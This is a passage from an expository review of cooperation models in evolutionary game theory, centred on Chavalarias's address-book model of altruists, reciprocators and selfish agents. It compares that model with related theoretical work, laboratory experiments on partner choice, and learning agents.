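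A *resting point* is a mix in which all types earn the same on average, so selection does not change their shares. For e = 0.7 and p = 0.25, Chavalarias solved the payoff formulas numerically and found one at 26% altruists, 23% reciprocators and 51% selfish agents. He also simulated 1,000 agents, starting with 19% reciprocators and 1% altruists, after the assumed drift. The population moved towards the predicted mix and circled around it until the run ended after about 250 average lifetimes.

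The 2005 version gives p = 0.25 in the text but p = 0.2 in the caption to this run. The caption must be wrong, because at p = 0.2 an altruist in this mix would earn 0.99 per period and a selfish agent 0.87, while at p = 0.25 the formulas give nearly equal earnings. Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Source of income | Altruist | Reciprocator | Selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
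| Moving first, to a contact | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Moving first, to a stranger | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Answering agents who come back | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Answering agents who come by chance | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents get their income by cheating altruists, both those they know and those who approach them by chance. Altruists earn less from chance meetings but receive return visits, and reciprocators supply about 60% of the income from those visits. Reciprocators earn less than selfish agents when they deal with altruists, but they make up the difference because altruists come back to them.

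In this mix, agents cooperate on about a third of first moves and half of the answers. The average agent earns 0.92, compared with 0.50 if everyone defected and 1.50 if everyone cooperated, so the mix achieves about 42% of the possible gain from cooperation.

When individuals lived for 100 periods, Chavalarias found such mixes in a claw-shaped region around the line p = 0.5 − 0.35e. The more often partners are chosen at random, the less the population cooperates at the resting point. In most of these mixes, though not in the simulated case, reciprocators outnumber altruists, which agrees with experiments.

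With e = p = 0.3, the dilemma is too mild for a lasting mix of all three types. By the payoff formulas, the population settles at about 86% altruists and 14% reciprocators. Reciprocators still defect against strangers because there are too few reciprocators to make cooperating with a stranger worthwhile. About 96% of all first moves are nevertheless cooperative. Reciprocators gain by defecting against strangers, while altruists gain from the reciprocators who come back to them, and these gains balance when reciprocators make up 14% of the population. A selfish newcomer would earn 1.25 per period, compared with 1.38 for the residents.

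### Why the population circles

At the start of the run with three types, an altruist earns about 2.46 per period, because there are 19 reciprocators for every altruist, all looking for a partner to return to. Within about three generations, altruists rise from 1% to 8% of the population, and reciprocators fall from 19% to about 16%. Selfish agents at first earn slightly more than reciprocators, 0.59 against 0.56, because they cheat altruists instead of returning their cooperation, as reciprocators do.

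The altruists' advantage shrinks as they spread, since each of them gets a smaller part of the reciprocators' visits, and it disappears when they reach about 14%. By then, there are enough altruists that their return visits make reciprocators earn slightly more than selfish agents. Both cooperative types then grow, but slowly, because the earnings of the three types differ by only about 2%. The population takes some 40 to 50 generations to cover half of the remaining distance to the resting point.

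The same formulas imply that an infinite population would return to the resting point without circling it. If there are too many or too few altruists for the number of reciprocators, selection halves the imbalance in three or four generations. If both types are too rare or both too common, selection takes about 50 generations to halve the deviation.

Chance must therefore keep changing the mix of types in the simulated population. Among 1,000 agents, the random choice of parents typically changes a type's share by about two percentage points per generation. When the altruists' share is ten points from its resting value of 26%, in the direction in which the population returns most slowly, selection moves it back by only about 0.14 points per generation. Over a long run, the share would typically stray from 26% by ten points or more. In a population of 100,000, it would stray by about a tenth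 as much.

The share of reciprocators changes first in these movements. When it happens to rise, altruists earn more than the others and become more common within a few generations. When it happens to fall, selfish agents gain on the altruists. Chavalarias names chance variation as one likely reason the simulation departs from the calculated path, along with differences in the strength of selection around the resting point.

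A finite population cannot go on like this forever unless mutation or migration brings lost types back, and Chavalarias's simulations had neither. If reciprocators disappeared by chance at e = 0.7 and p = 0.25, altruists would earn less than selfish agents however common they were, and the population would return to full defection. At e = p = 0.3, losing the reciprocators would do no harm, because altruists can resist selfish agents on their own when they are common.

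### What popularity does to the mix

These results depend on the assumption that the altruist loses nothing by answering a cheat. The resting point provides a simple test because the three types differ in how often they play. The following results come from subtracting p = 0.25 for every interaction, so that a meeting between two defectors has no value in itself.

| | Altruist | Reciprocator | Selfish agent |
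|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions per period | 2.69 | 1.87 | 1.71 |
| Earnings before the subtraction | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Earnings after the subtraction | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

These counts include visits by cheats who return to altruists, about 0.57 per altruist per period, which Chavalarias's activity formula leaves out. Even with his figure of 2.12 interactions, altruists would come last after the subtraction, with 0.40.

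The mix is then no longer an equilibrium. The altruists' share falls, and it falls faster as they become rarer, because each has to serve more cheats. According to the formulas, the population ends with no altruists and roughly a fifth reciprocators, and everyone defects.

Full cooperation is also less secure under this accounting. Without the subtraction, a population of altruists resists selfish newcomers if e is below 1 − 2p, or 40% at p = 0.3. With it, a long-lived altruist earns 2(1 − 2p) and a selfish newcomer (1 + e)(1 − p). The altruists then hold out only if

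e < (1 − 3p) / (1 − p)

At p = 0.3 the limit is 14%. At e = 0.3, the newcomer would earn 0.91 and the altruists 0.80.

### When reciprocators give way to altruists

In the repeated game between fixed partners, cooperation tends to fail instead because altruists, who always cooperate, can replace the tit-for-tat players who keep defectors out. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studied constant defectors, tit-for-tat players and altruists in finite populations with mutation. The populations moved from defection to tit-for-tat, then to altruism, and then back to defection. Defection is the only *strict Nash equilibrium* of the three, meaning anyone who departs from it earns less. Even so, the population can spend nearly all its time at tit-for-tat.

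*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) explains how altruists can spread among tit-for-tat players. They can spread by neutral drift, and they have an advantage if keeping track of partners' moves lowers tit-for-tat players' payoffs. Mistakes also favor altruists because, as Baek and colleagues point out, a single accidental defection can start a long exchange of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players, while altruists ignore it. Once altruists are common, defectors can exploit them.

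Toupo and colleagues modeled an infinite population playing an endless game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Without mutation, almost every starting mix ends without defectors if playing tit-for-tat doesn't reduce a player's payoff, but defectors take over in the long run if it reduces the payoff even slightly. Mutation can prevent this takeover. For example, if a few offspring of tit-for-tat players become altruists, the population can enter a stable cycle in which cooperation keeps coming back. They found such cycles for each of the six possible one-way mutations, but only for certain combinations of payoff reduction and mutation rate. In the example, full defection is also stable, so the starting mix determines whether the population cycles or stops cooperating.

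They also cite a theorem that three strategies cannot produce a stable cycle of this kind without mutation. The theorem applies to replicator equations in which a fixed table gives the payoff for each pairing. Chavalarias's payoffs do not fit such a table because the number of interactions depends on the mix of strategies, so the theorem does not rule out a stable cycle in his model. The calculation for his resting point is nevertheless consistent with the theorem.

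The address-book model partly avoids the gradual loss of reciprocity. Reciprocators and altruists behave identically only if there are no selfish agents and reciprocators exceed the cooperation threshold, which is 43% at p = 0.3, and drift can then change their shares freely. Below the threshold, reciprocators defect against strangers but altruists do not, so selection acts on the difference and holds reciprocators at about 14% when e = 0.3.

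Steady mutation can also protect reciprocity where drift would otherwise erode it. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated repeated games in which players respond to the last one or two rounds. He writes that cooperation is never fully stable, and he too finds that populations typically lose it when drift makes reciprocators too lenient. One set of simulations used a very hard dilemma, in which cooperating cost 95% of the benefit it gave. Nowak counted a population as cooperative from when its average payoff rose above 90% of the maximum until it fell below 70%.

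With 1,000 players and strong selection, populations spent nearly all their time cooperating if between 0.5% and 5% of strategy updates were random mutations. With fewer than one mutation in 10,000 updates, they spent more time defecting than cooperating. More mutation shortened the periods of defection at every population size, because it supplied the tit-for-tat-like players that can invade defectors. In a population of 100, it also shortened the periods of cooperation. In populations of 500 and 1,000, the periods of cooperation stayed about as long or grew longer as mutation increased, until it became so frequent that it overwhelmed selection. Nowak attributes this to a diverse community of strategies, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation.

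These simulations used a game without partner choice, so their rates do not carry over to models with address books. The mechanism is still relevant because the mix of three types is at risk whenever chance removes its reciprocators, and mutation would bring them back.

Cycles also appear among agents who calculate what is best for them. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) let each agent inherit a weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to its partner's payoff. Each pair plays once, and both agents know each other's weight and choose the best move according to their own weighted payoffs. Reproduction depends only on the real payoffs. The payoff is 5 for cheating a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated, while the reward for mutual cooperation, R, varies.

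An agent whose weight is above (5 − R)/5 keeps cooperating with a cooperator, and one whose weight is above 0.2 keeps cooperating even with a defector. With R = 4.5, agents with weights below 0.1 always defect, those above 0.2 always cooperate, and those in between cooperate conditionally. Conditional cooperators can exist only if R is above 4, and defectors take over below that value.

Above it, defectors, conditional cooperators and unconditional cooperators replace each other in turn. When two conditional cooperators meet, they sometimes both defect, because each is willing to do what the other does. Unconditional cooperators avoid these failures and spread once defectors are rare. As unconditional cooperators displace conditional ones, defectors multiply by exploiting them. Conditional cooperators then do better again because they refuse to cooperate with defectors. The simulations used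 10,000 agents with a mutation rate of 1 in 1,000 and began with only selfish agents. On a grid where agents play their neighbours, the cycles were weaker and there were fewer defectors.

In general, the condition on R requires the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection to add up to more than the payoffs for cheating and being cheated. In Chavalarias's game both sums equal 1, because he sets r = 1 − p, so the game lies exactly where the range for conditional cooperators closes. His reciprocators can exist only because he defines them by their behaviour instead of deriving them from a fixed concern for others.

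### Partners who can leave

No cooperative state is permanently safe when agents can leave their partners. Graser and colleagues prove that, as in the game between fixed partners, a neutral mutant can make any equilibrium with a finite number of strategies vulnerable to invasion by a second mutant.

The option to leave nevertheless raised the amount of cooperation in Graser and colleagues' simulations. Averaged over benefit-to-cost ratios from 1 to 6 and continuation probabilities from 0.01 to 0.95, cooperation was 42% higher with the option than without it. They warn against reading much into the exact figure, because it would be larger with ratios up to 5 and somewhat smaller with ratios up to 7. But cooperation was at least as high with the option at every combination they tried.

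Part of the gain comes from slower collapses. Graser and colleagues compared two strategies that both defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards. If a partner defects in the second round or later, one strategy leaves and the other stays and defects forever. Cooperation collapses in the same two steps under both. First, a mutant that never punishes spreads by drift, because nobody defects after the first round, so there is nothing to punish. Then constant defectors exploit these lenient players.

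The two strategies are equally vulnerable if mutants are so rare that each one vanishes or takes over before the next arrives. They differ when defectors arrive while the population still contains both punishers and lenient players. Punishers who leave return defectors to the pool of single players, where the defectors increasingly meet each other, while cooperators keep their partners. With b = 3 and a continuation probability of 0.8, defectors then need a larger share of lenient players to take over. Selection also removes more of the lenient players while the defectors are dying out.

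When defectors are very rare, leaving a cheat has a drawback because it frees the cheat to find another victim. A player who stays and defects keeps the cheat in a pairing that yields it nothing after its first success. Graser and colleagues show that this advantage of staying disappears when defectors are more common. On every path to lasting cooperation in a population of these two strategies and constant defectors, players who leave do better than those who stay and defect.

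In Graser and colleagues' model, the option to leave also rules out equilibria in which everyone cooperates from the first meeting. Everybody has exactly one partner in every round, so a cheat can defect once, leave and start again with someone new without missing a game. Altruists in the address-book model cooperate from the first meeting and can still resist selfish agents at e = p = 0.3. In that model a cheat has only 1.3 interactions per period instead of 2, because nobody returns to it.

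*Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) examines how long partners have to defect before they can safely cooperate. Each agent follows a fixed sequence of moves, such as one defection followed by cooperation. Two partners continue as long as their moves match, and start the sequence again after any round when they differ. A cheat therefore has to repeat the opening defections, which Russell and colleagues call a hazing period.

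If the future counts almost as much as the present, the number of opening defections must be greater than

(T − R) / (R − P)

where T is the payoff for cheating, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains once, and the bottom is what each extra round of mutual defection takes away from it. With Chavalarias's payoffs the fraction equals p/(1 − 2p). One opening defection is enough at p = 0.25 or p = 0.3, but at p = 0.4 agents need three.

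Some stable sequences are easier to reach than others. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and sequences of seven moves, 17 sequences are stable, including constant defection. Russell and colleagues started the population from 100,000 random mixes and recorded where it ended. The sequences it reached most often had long hazing periods. The most profitable sequence starts cooperating as early as it safely can, but the population reached it less often as sequences became longer, because many other sequences exploit it by defecting at some step. Populations therefore tend to settle on stable cooperation with more rounds of hazing than necessary.

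As sequences become longer and agents more patient, a smaller share of the starting mixes leads to full defection, and in the limit almost none does. This no longer holds if partnerships sometimes restart by accident, which makes the pair repeat the hazing. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, stable cooperation is impossible if half or more of the rounds end in an accidental restart.

Russell and colleagues also prove that no mixture that includes constant defectors is evolutionarily stable in their game, because no sequence earns more against a constant defector than defectors earn against each other. Their proof does not apply to the address-book mix, which has 51% selfish agents and is stable in an infinite population. An altruist's earnings there depend on how many other altruists share its returning visitors, as well as on its average payoff across types. This is why altruists recover when they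 become rare.

### Reciprocators and defectors without altruists

Cooperation can last in a mixed population without altruists. *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence* models a population of altruists, defectors and reciprocators. The reciprocators help everyone in their group if they received help in the previous round, and otherwise help only those with a good reputation. Whenever the benefit of helping is more than twice its cost, the population settles into a stable mixture of reciprocators and defectors from every starting point that contains all three types.

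The balance comes from the reciprocators' own generosity. When they are rare, they have usually received no help, so they help only each other. When they are common, nearly all of them have just received help, and they pass it on to defectors as well. For groups of N agents, benefit b and cost c, their share settles at

1 − (c / (b − c))^(1/(N − 1))

With b = 3 and c = 1, this comes to 50% in pairs, 16% in groups of five and 7% in groups of ten. In pairs, agents help in 37.5% of cases, close to the 42% cooperation rate in the address-book mix at the same benefit-to-cost ratio.

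The altruists die out because only agents that behave exactly like the reciprocators get a good reputation. An altruist also helps agents with a bad reputation, so reciprocators treat it like a defector, even though helping still lowers its payoff. In Chavalarias's model, reciprocators ignore how an altruist treats others and return to anyone who has cooperated with them, which keeps altruists in the population.

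## What experiments and learning agents show

The mix of altruists, reciprocators and selfish agents that survives in the address-book model is supposed to resemble the mix found in experiments with people. This comparison is the most direct link between the model and data, but experiments in which people choose their partners test more of the argument.

### The mix of types

Reciprocators are hard to identify in a group where nobody cooperates. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr introduced a method that avoids this problem. Participants play a public goods game, in which each member of a group can pay into a common pot that benefits all of them. They state in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Their answers therefore include responses to situations that may never come up in play, which André calls silent.

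The share of people who count as conditional cooperators, the experimenters' name for reciprocators, depends on how strictly one defines them. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, cite the 2001 experiment for a share of up to 50%. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, used that experiment's method with a wider range of incentives and identified a quarter of their participants as "strong" conditional cooperators.

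Both figures are far above the 1.6% of reciprocators that altruists need to enter at e = 0.7 and p = 0.25 if they lose nothing by answering cheats. If they lose p for every visitor, they need 34%, which lies between the two estimates. Whether an ordinary group of people contains enough reciprocators for altruists to gain therefore depends on how much altruists lose by answering cheats, which is also unsettled in the theory.

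Chavalarias supports the model by noting that reciprocators outnumber altruists at most of its resting points, as they do in experiments. This is a weak test because he chose the three types to match what experimenters had reported, so the model predicts only their proportions, which vary with e and p. At e = p = 0.3, the population settles at 86% altruists and 14% reciprocators, whereas reciprocators are more common in experiments. A stronger test would check whether the mix of types differs as the formulas predict between communities where people deal with strangers more or less often.

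The model's account of how reciprocators behave among defectors has better support. In repeated games of fixed length, cooperation typically starts at 50–60% and falls to around 10% in the last rounds, according to the survey that Wang and colleagues cite. The usual explanation is that conditional cooperators contribute less once they are grouped with free riders. Such a group ends up close to the start of the second step in Chavalarias's scenario, where almost everyone defects but some would cooperate if others did.

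### Changing partners in the laboratory

In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) tested whether people can prevent this decline by changing partners. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) describe the design in detail in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*. Participants recruited online played in groups of about 20. At the start, a fifth of all possible links were created at random, giving each player about four neighbours. In each round, a player either paid 50 points per neighbour to give each of them 100 points, or did nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another.

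In the *fixed* networks, links stayed the same throughout. After every round, the computer picked 10% of all pairs in the *viscous* networks and 30% in the *fluid* networks. One member of each chosen pair learned what the other had just done and could make or break the link between them. In a group of 20, each player made on average about one such decision per round in the viscous networks and about three in the fluid ones. Cooperation declined in the fixed and viscous networks and when the experimenters reshuffled all links every round, but it remained stable in the fluid networks.

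Wang and colleagues found an effect at much lower rates of change. Groups of 24 played for 12 rounds, and each player started with five partners. Depending on the game, players could make up to one, three or five changes to their links after every round, every third round or every sixth round. They could propose a link to anyone, but both players had to agree to it. Either player could end a link alone. When players could make changes at least every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, then collapsed as the last round approached. Even a single change every third round, three in the whole game, raised cooperation significantly.

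Wang and colleagues attribute the stronger effect to the players' freedom to choose whom to link to and to the need for consent. Their sample is a reason for some caution, because only 108 people took part in the 94 games of 24 players each, so the average participant played about 21 times. The statistical analysis allows for experience, but many players knew the game well, which may help explain why cooperation was higher from the start in groups with changeable links.

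Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, also found more cooperation when participants could break links, and most of the links they broke were with defectors. But in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (2013), which covered 1,529 people in 90 networks, cooperation was highest when links changed at an intermediate rate. People kept many links, even to defectors, when links changed too slowly. When links changed too fast, defectors reconnected with cooperators faster than cooperators could get away, and cooperators began to defect in return.

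This failure at high speed resembles the altruist's position in the address-book model, where cheats can always come back. In these experiments, people who cannot keep cheats away start to reciprocate, whereas an altruist keeps cooperating.

### Popularity or better company

Partner choice can help cooperators by giving them more partners, which Chavalarias calls popularity, or partners who cooperate more often, which is assortment. Having more partners helps a cooperator only if its average payoff per link is positive. The table compares the payoffs per link in the model and the experiments. In all of them, having no link yields zero.

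| Setting | Cooperator with a cooperator | Cooperator with a defector | Two defectors, each | Share of cooperating partners a cooperator needs to gain from its links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chavalarias, p = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | Any share above 0 |
| Wang and colleagues, original payoffs | 4 | −1 | 1 | 20% |
| Rand and colleagues | 50 | −50 | 0 | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues, modified payoffs | 4 | −5 | −1 | 56% |

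At the entry threshold in the address-book model, fewer than 2% of an altruist's returning visitors cooperate with it. An altruist with such visitors would lose points under all three laboratory payoffs. The payoffs of Rand and colleagues match the version of the model in which everyone loses p = 1/3 per interaction, and altruists there need about 50% reciprocators to enter. These experiments therefore do not test the low entry threshold, which requires that altruists lose nothing by being popular.

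In Wang and colleagues' games with the original payoffs, cooperators gained mainly by meeting each other. Links between two cooperators were more common than expected by chance, and links between a cooperator and a defector were rarer. Cooperators were more reluctant to form links with defectors, accepting about 40% of defectors' proposals, but they rarely cut existing ones. Only 10% of all changes were deletions.

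Defectors also differed from Chavalarias's selfish agents, who look for altruists to cheat. They were more than twice as likely to propose links to other defectors as to cooperators, which was a poor choice if they wanted points. With a 40% chance of acceptance, a proposal to a cooperator was worth about 2.8 points per round as long as the cooperator kept cooperating, while a proposal to a defector was worth at most 1. A refused proposal used up one of their changes, and defectors may have overestimated how often they would be refused.

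When players could make three or five changes to their links per round, cooperators could not benefit for long from having more partners. Each group started with 60 of 276 possible links, and by round 4 nearly everyone was linked to everyone else. In a complete network, all players have the same number of partners, and a cooperator's partners are no more cooperative than a defector's. Cooperation still stayed high for several more rounds, which suggests that players cooperated because they expected others to. When a few defectors appeared late in the game, cooperators began to defect instead of cutting their links to them, and defection spread through the group.

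The design contributed to this collapse because players chose one action per round for all their partners. Someone who answered a defector with defection therefore also defected against every cooperator they were linked to. In Chavalarias's model, a reciprocator answers each visitor separately.

Wang and colleagues then raised the losses from dealing with defectors (last row of the table). Deletions rose to 22% of all link changes, and in seven of nine groups with changeable links, cooperation was above 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. Players who could change all 23 of their possible links each round cooperated no more than those who could change five.

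In the address-book model, a loss from each meeting has the opposite effect on the altruists, because they must serve every cheat who comes back. Wang and colleagues' participants could refuse or drop defectors, and higher losses gave them a reason to do so. The size of a cooperator's loss to a cheat therefore matters less than whether the cooperator can avoid another such meeting.

Popularity probably played a larger part in the experiment by Rand and colleagues, where a player could create a link without the other's consent, much as a first mover in the address-book model can visit anyone. Participants preferred to form links with cooperators and break links with defectors, which tends to give cooperators more partners. But Jordan and colleagues attribute the incentive to cooperate to the links that cooperators formed and kept with each other, so assortment also contributed.

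In both experiments, any two linked players dealt with each other, so neither experiment could reveal the one-way links that would distinguish the model's authorities from members of a clique.

### Cooperating to keep a partner

Unlike Chavalarias's selfish agents, people seem to consider the chance of losing a partner. Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022), in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection…*, tested this with 519 Americans and 520 Japanese in a game that, like Chavalarias's, is played in turns.

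One player, the truster, received 100 points and could send some of them to the other, the responder. The experimenters tripled these points, and the responder decided how much to return. The truster could then give up points to take away three times as many from the responder. Each participant played both roles, against a program they believed to be a person. Half knew they could switch to a new partner after two games, and the others knew they would keep the same one.

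After the games, participants rated how easily the people around them can find new friends and partners. Those who gave higher ratings punished less and, overall, reciprocated more. Among the Japanese, and among the Americans who could switch partners, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with returning about five percentage points more. Among Americans who knew they would keep their partner, the rating was unrelated to how much they returned. Telling people they could switch partners did not change how much they punished.

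Reciprocity in the study was thus linked more to people's general beliefs about their surroundings than to the rules of the game they played. This evidence is correlational, and participants gave their ratings after playing, so the game could have influenced those ratings. Participants also only imagined that their points were worth money.

Of the participants who could switch partners, 38% did. The odds of leaving were about 4.5 times as high if the partner had returned too little, and about three times as high if the partner had punished them. Out-for-tat agents also leave partners who defect. The response to punishment suggests a disadvantage for reciprocators who punish, since they may drive away partners who would have cooperated.

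Responders in this study returned 44% of the tripled points on average. A truster who sent 70 points got back an average of 92, so trusting a stranger produced a net gain. In the model's terms, these participants were already above the cooperation threshold.

Jordan and colleagues found signs of the same foresight in the networks of the 2011 experiment. In every kind of network, players who had defected were more likely to switch to cooperation if more of their neighbours cooperated. But Jordan and colleagues conclude that in the more dynamic networks, defectors were fairly likely to switch whatever their neighbours did, and suggest that these players wanted to attract new cooperative partners.

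Some of the cooperation in experiments with partner choice may come from selfish people who plan ahead. In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) designed an experiment to distinguish this explanation from one based on concern for others. They classified participants as egoistic or prosocial, then formed networks of egoists only, prosocial people only, or equal numbers of both. They expected that letting participants change partners would raise cooperation only in networks that included prosocial people, and they report that a prosocial orientation does foster cooperation.

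The all-egoist networks come closest to Chavalarias's starting point, but their members may cooperate to attract partners, which Chavalarias's selfish agents do only when they move first.

### Agents that learn

Learning programs can start with no disposition to cooperate. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns to favor those that bring higher rewards. Anastassacos and colleagues showed that partner selection can lead selfish agents of this kind to cooperate. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out mathematically when this happens.

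Their payoffs are Chavalarias's in other units: b for mutual cooperation, c for mutual defection, b + c for cheating and 0 for being cheated. Each agent has only one trait, its probability of cooperating, so it cannot answer cooperation with cooperation. An agent plays a fixed number of rounds and then adjusts this probability according to its rewards. One of four rules decides whether it keeps its partner from round to round:

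- stay only if both cooperated (out-for-tat);
- stay only if both defected;
- always stay;
- always switch.

Under the last two rules, every population ends in full defection, because cooperating has no effect on whom an agent meets next. With two rounds, either of the other rules moves agents towards cooperation if

b · V > 2c

where V is the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. The right side is what an agent gives up by cooperating in both rounds. The left side is the gain from a better partner in the second round. Under out-for-tat, an agent that cooperates keeps a cooperative partner. Under the reverse rule, an agent that defects may be stuck with a defector. Either way, the difference in the next partner's expected cooperation is V. If all agents are alike, V is zero and one partner is as good as another.

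The variance of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1/4, so the benefit must be more than eight times the cost, which corresponds to p below 0.11. The paper states a limit of four times, but this does not follow from its formula. The requirement is less strict when agents play more rounds.

The condition resembles the altruists' break-even share. If 10% of agents nearly always cooperate and the rest nearly always defect, V is about 0.09 and the benefit must be about 22 times the cost for cooperation to grow. If every agent cooperates 10% of the time, cooperation declines however large the benefit is. Even when cooperation grows, it never becomes complete in this model because the agents do not converge on a single strategy.

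Russell and colleagues also modelled the randomness in what each agent does and whom it meets. This randomness can make the agents' strategies diverge, so it could supply the variance that cooperation needs, as drift does in Chavalarias's account. But the model has no reciprocators, so it cannot show whether they would have to appear before altruists.

### The order of the two steps

None of these experiments starts from full defection or adds reciprocators first and altruists later. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) comes closest to the second step. It placed artificial players who always contributed everything in groups of 24 people, most of whom behaved like conditional cooperators. These players raised contributions only among their direct neighbours. In other groups, artificial players who contributed nothing lowered contributions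 about as readily. However, the networks were fixed, so nobody could seek out an altruist, and the mechanism that makes altruists successful in Chavalarias's model could not operate.

An experiment could combine this design with address books. The experimenters would first identify reciprocators by asking players how they would respond, let the group play until hardly anyone cooperated, and then add one or two artificial altruists whom players could visit again. With lives of about ten periods and e = p = 0.3, the payoff formulas imply that altruists need between 8% and 15% reciprocators, or two to four people in a group of 24, if they lose nothing by answering cheats. If they lose p for every visitor, they need about ten reciprocators.

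An ordinary group of 24 would include too many reciprocators, because an estimated 25% to 50% of people are conditional cooperators, or six to twelve per group. The experimenters would have to deliberately form groups with few of them.

Even this experiment would leave out the drift that is supposed to supply the reciprocators. Drift takes many generations, while a laboratory session lasts a few dozen rounds at most, with the same people throughout. Testing drift with people would require replacing participants over time, with newcomers learning from those already there.
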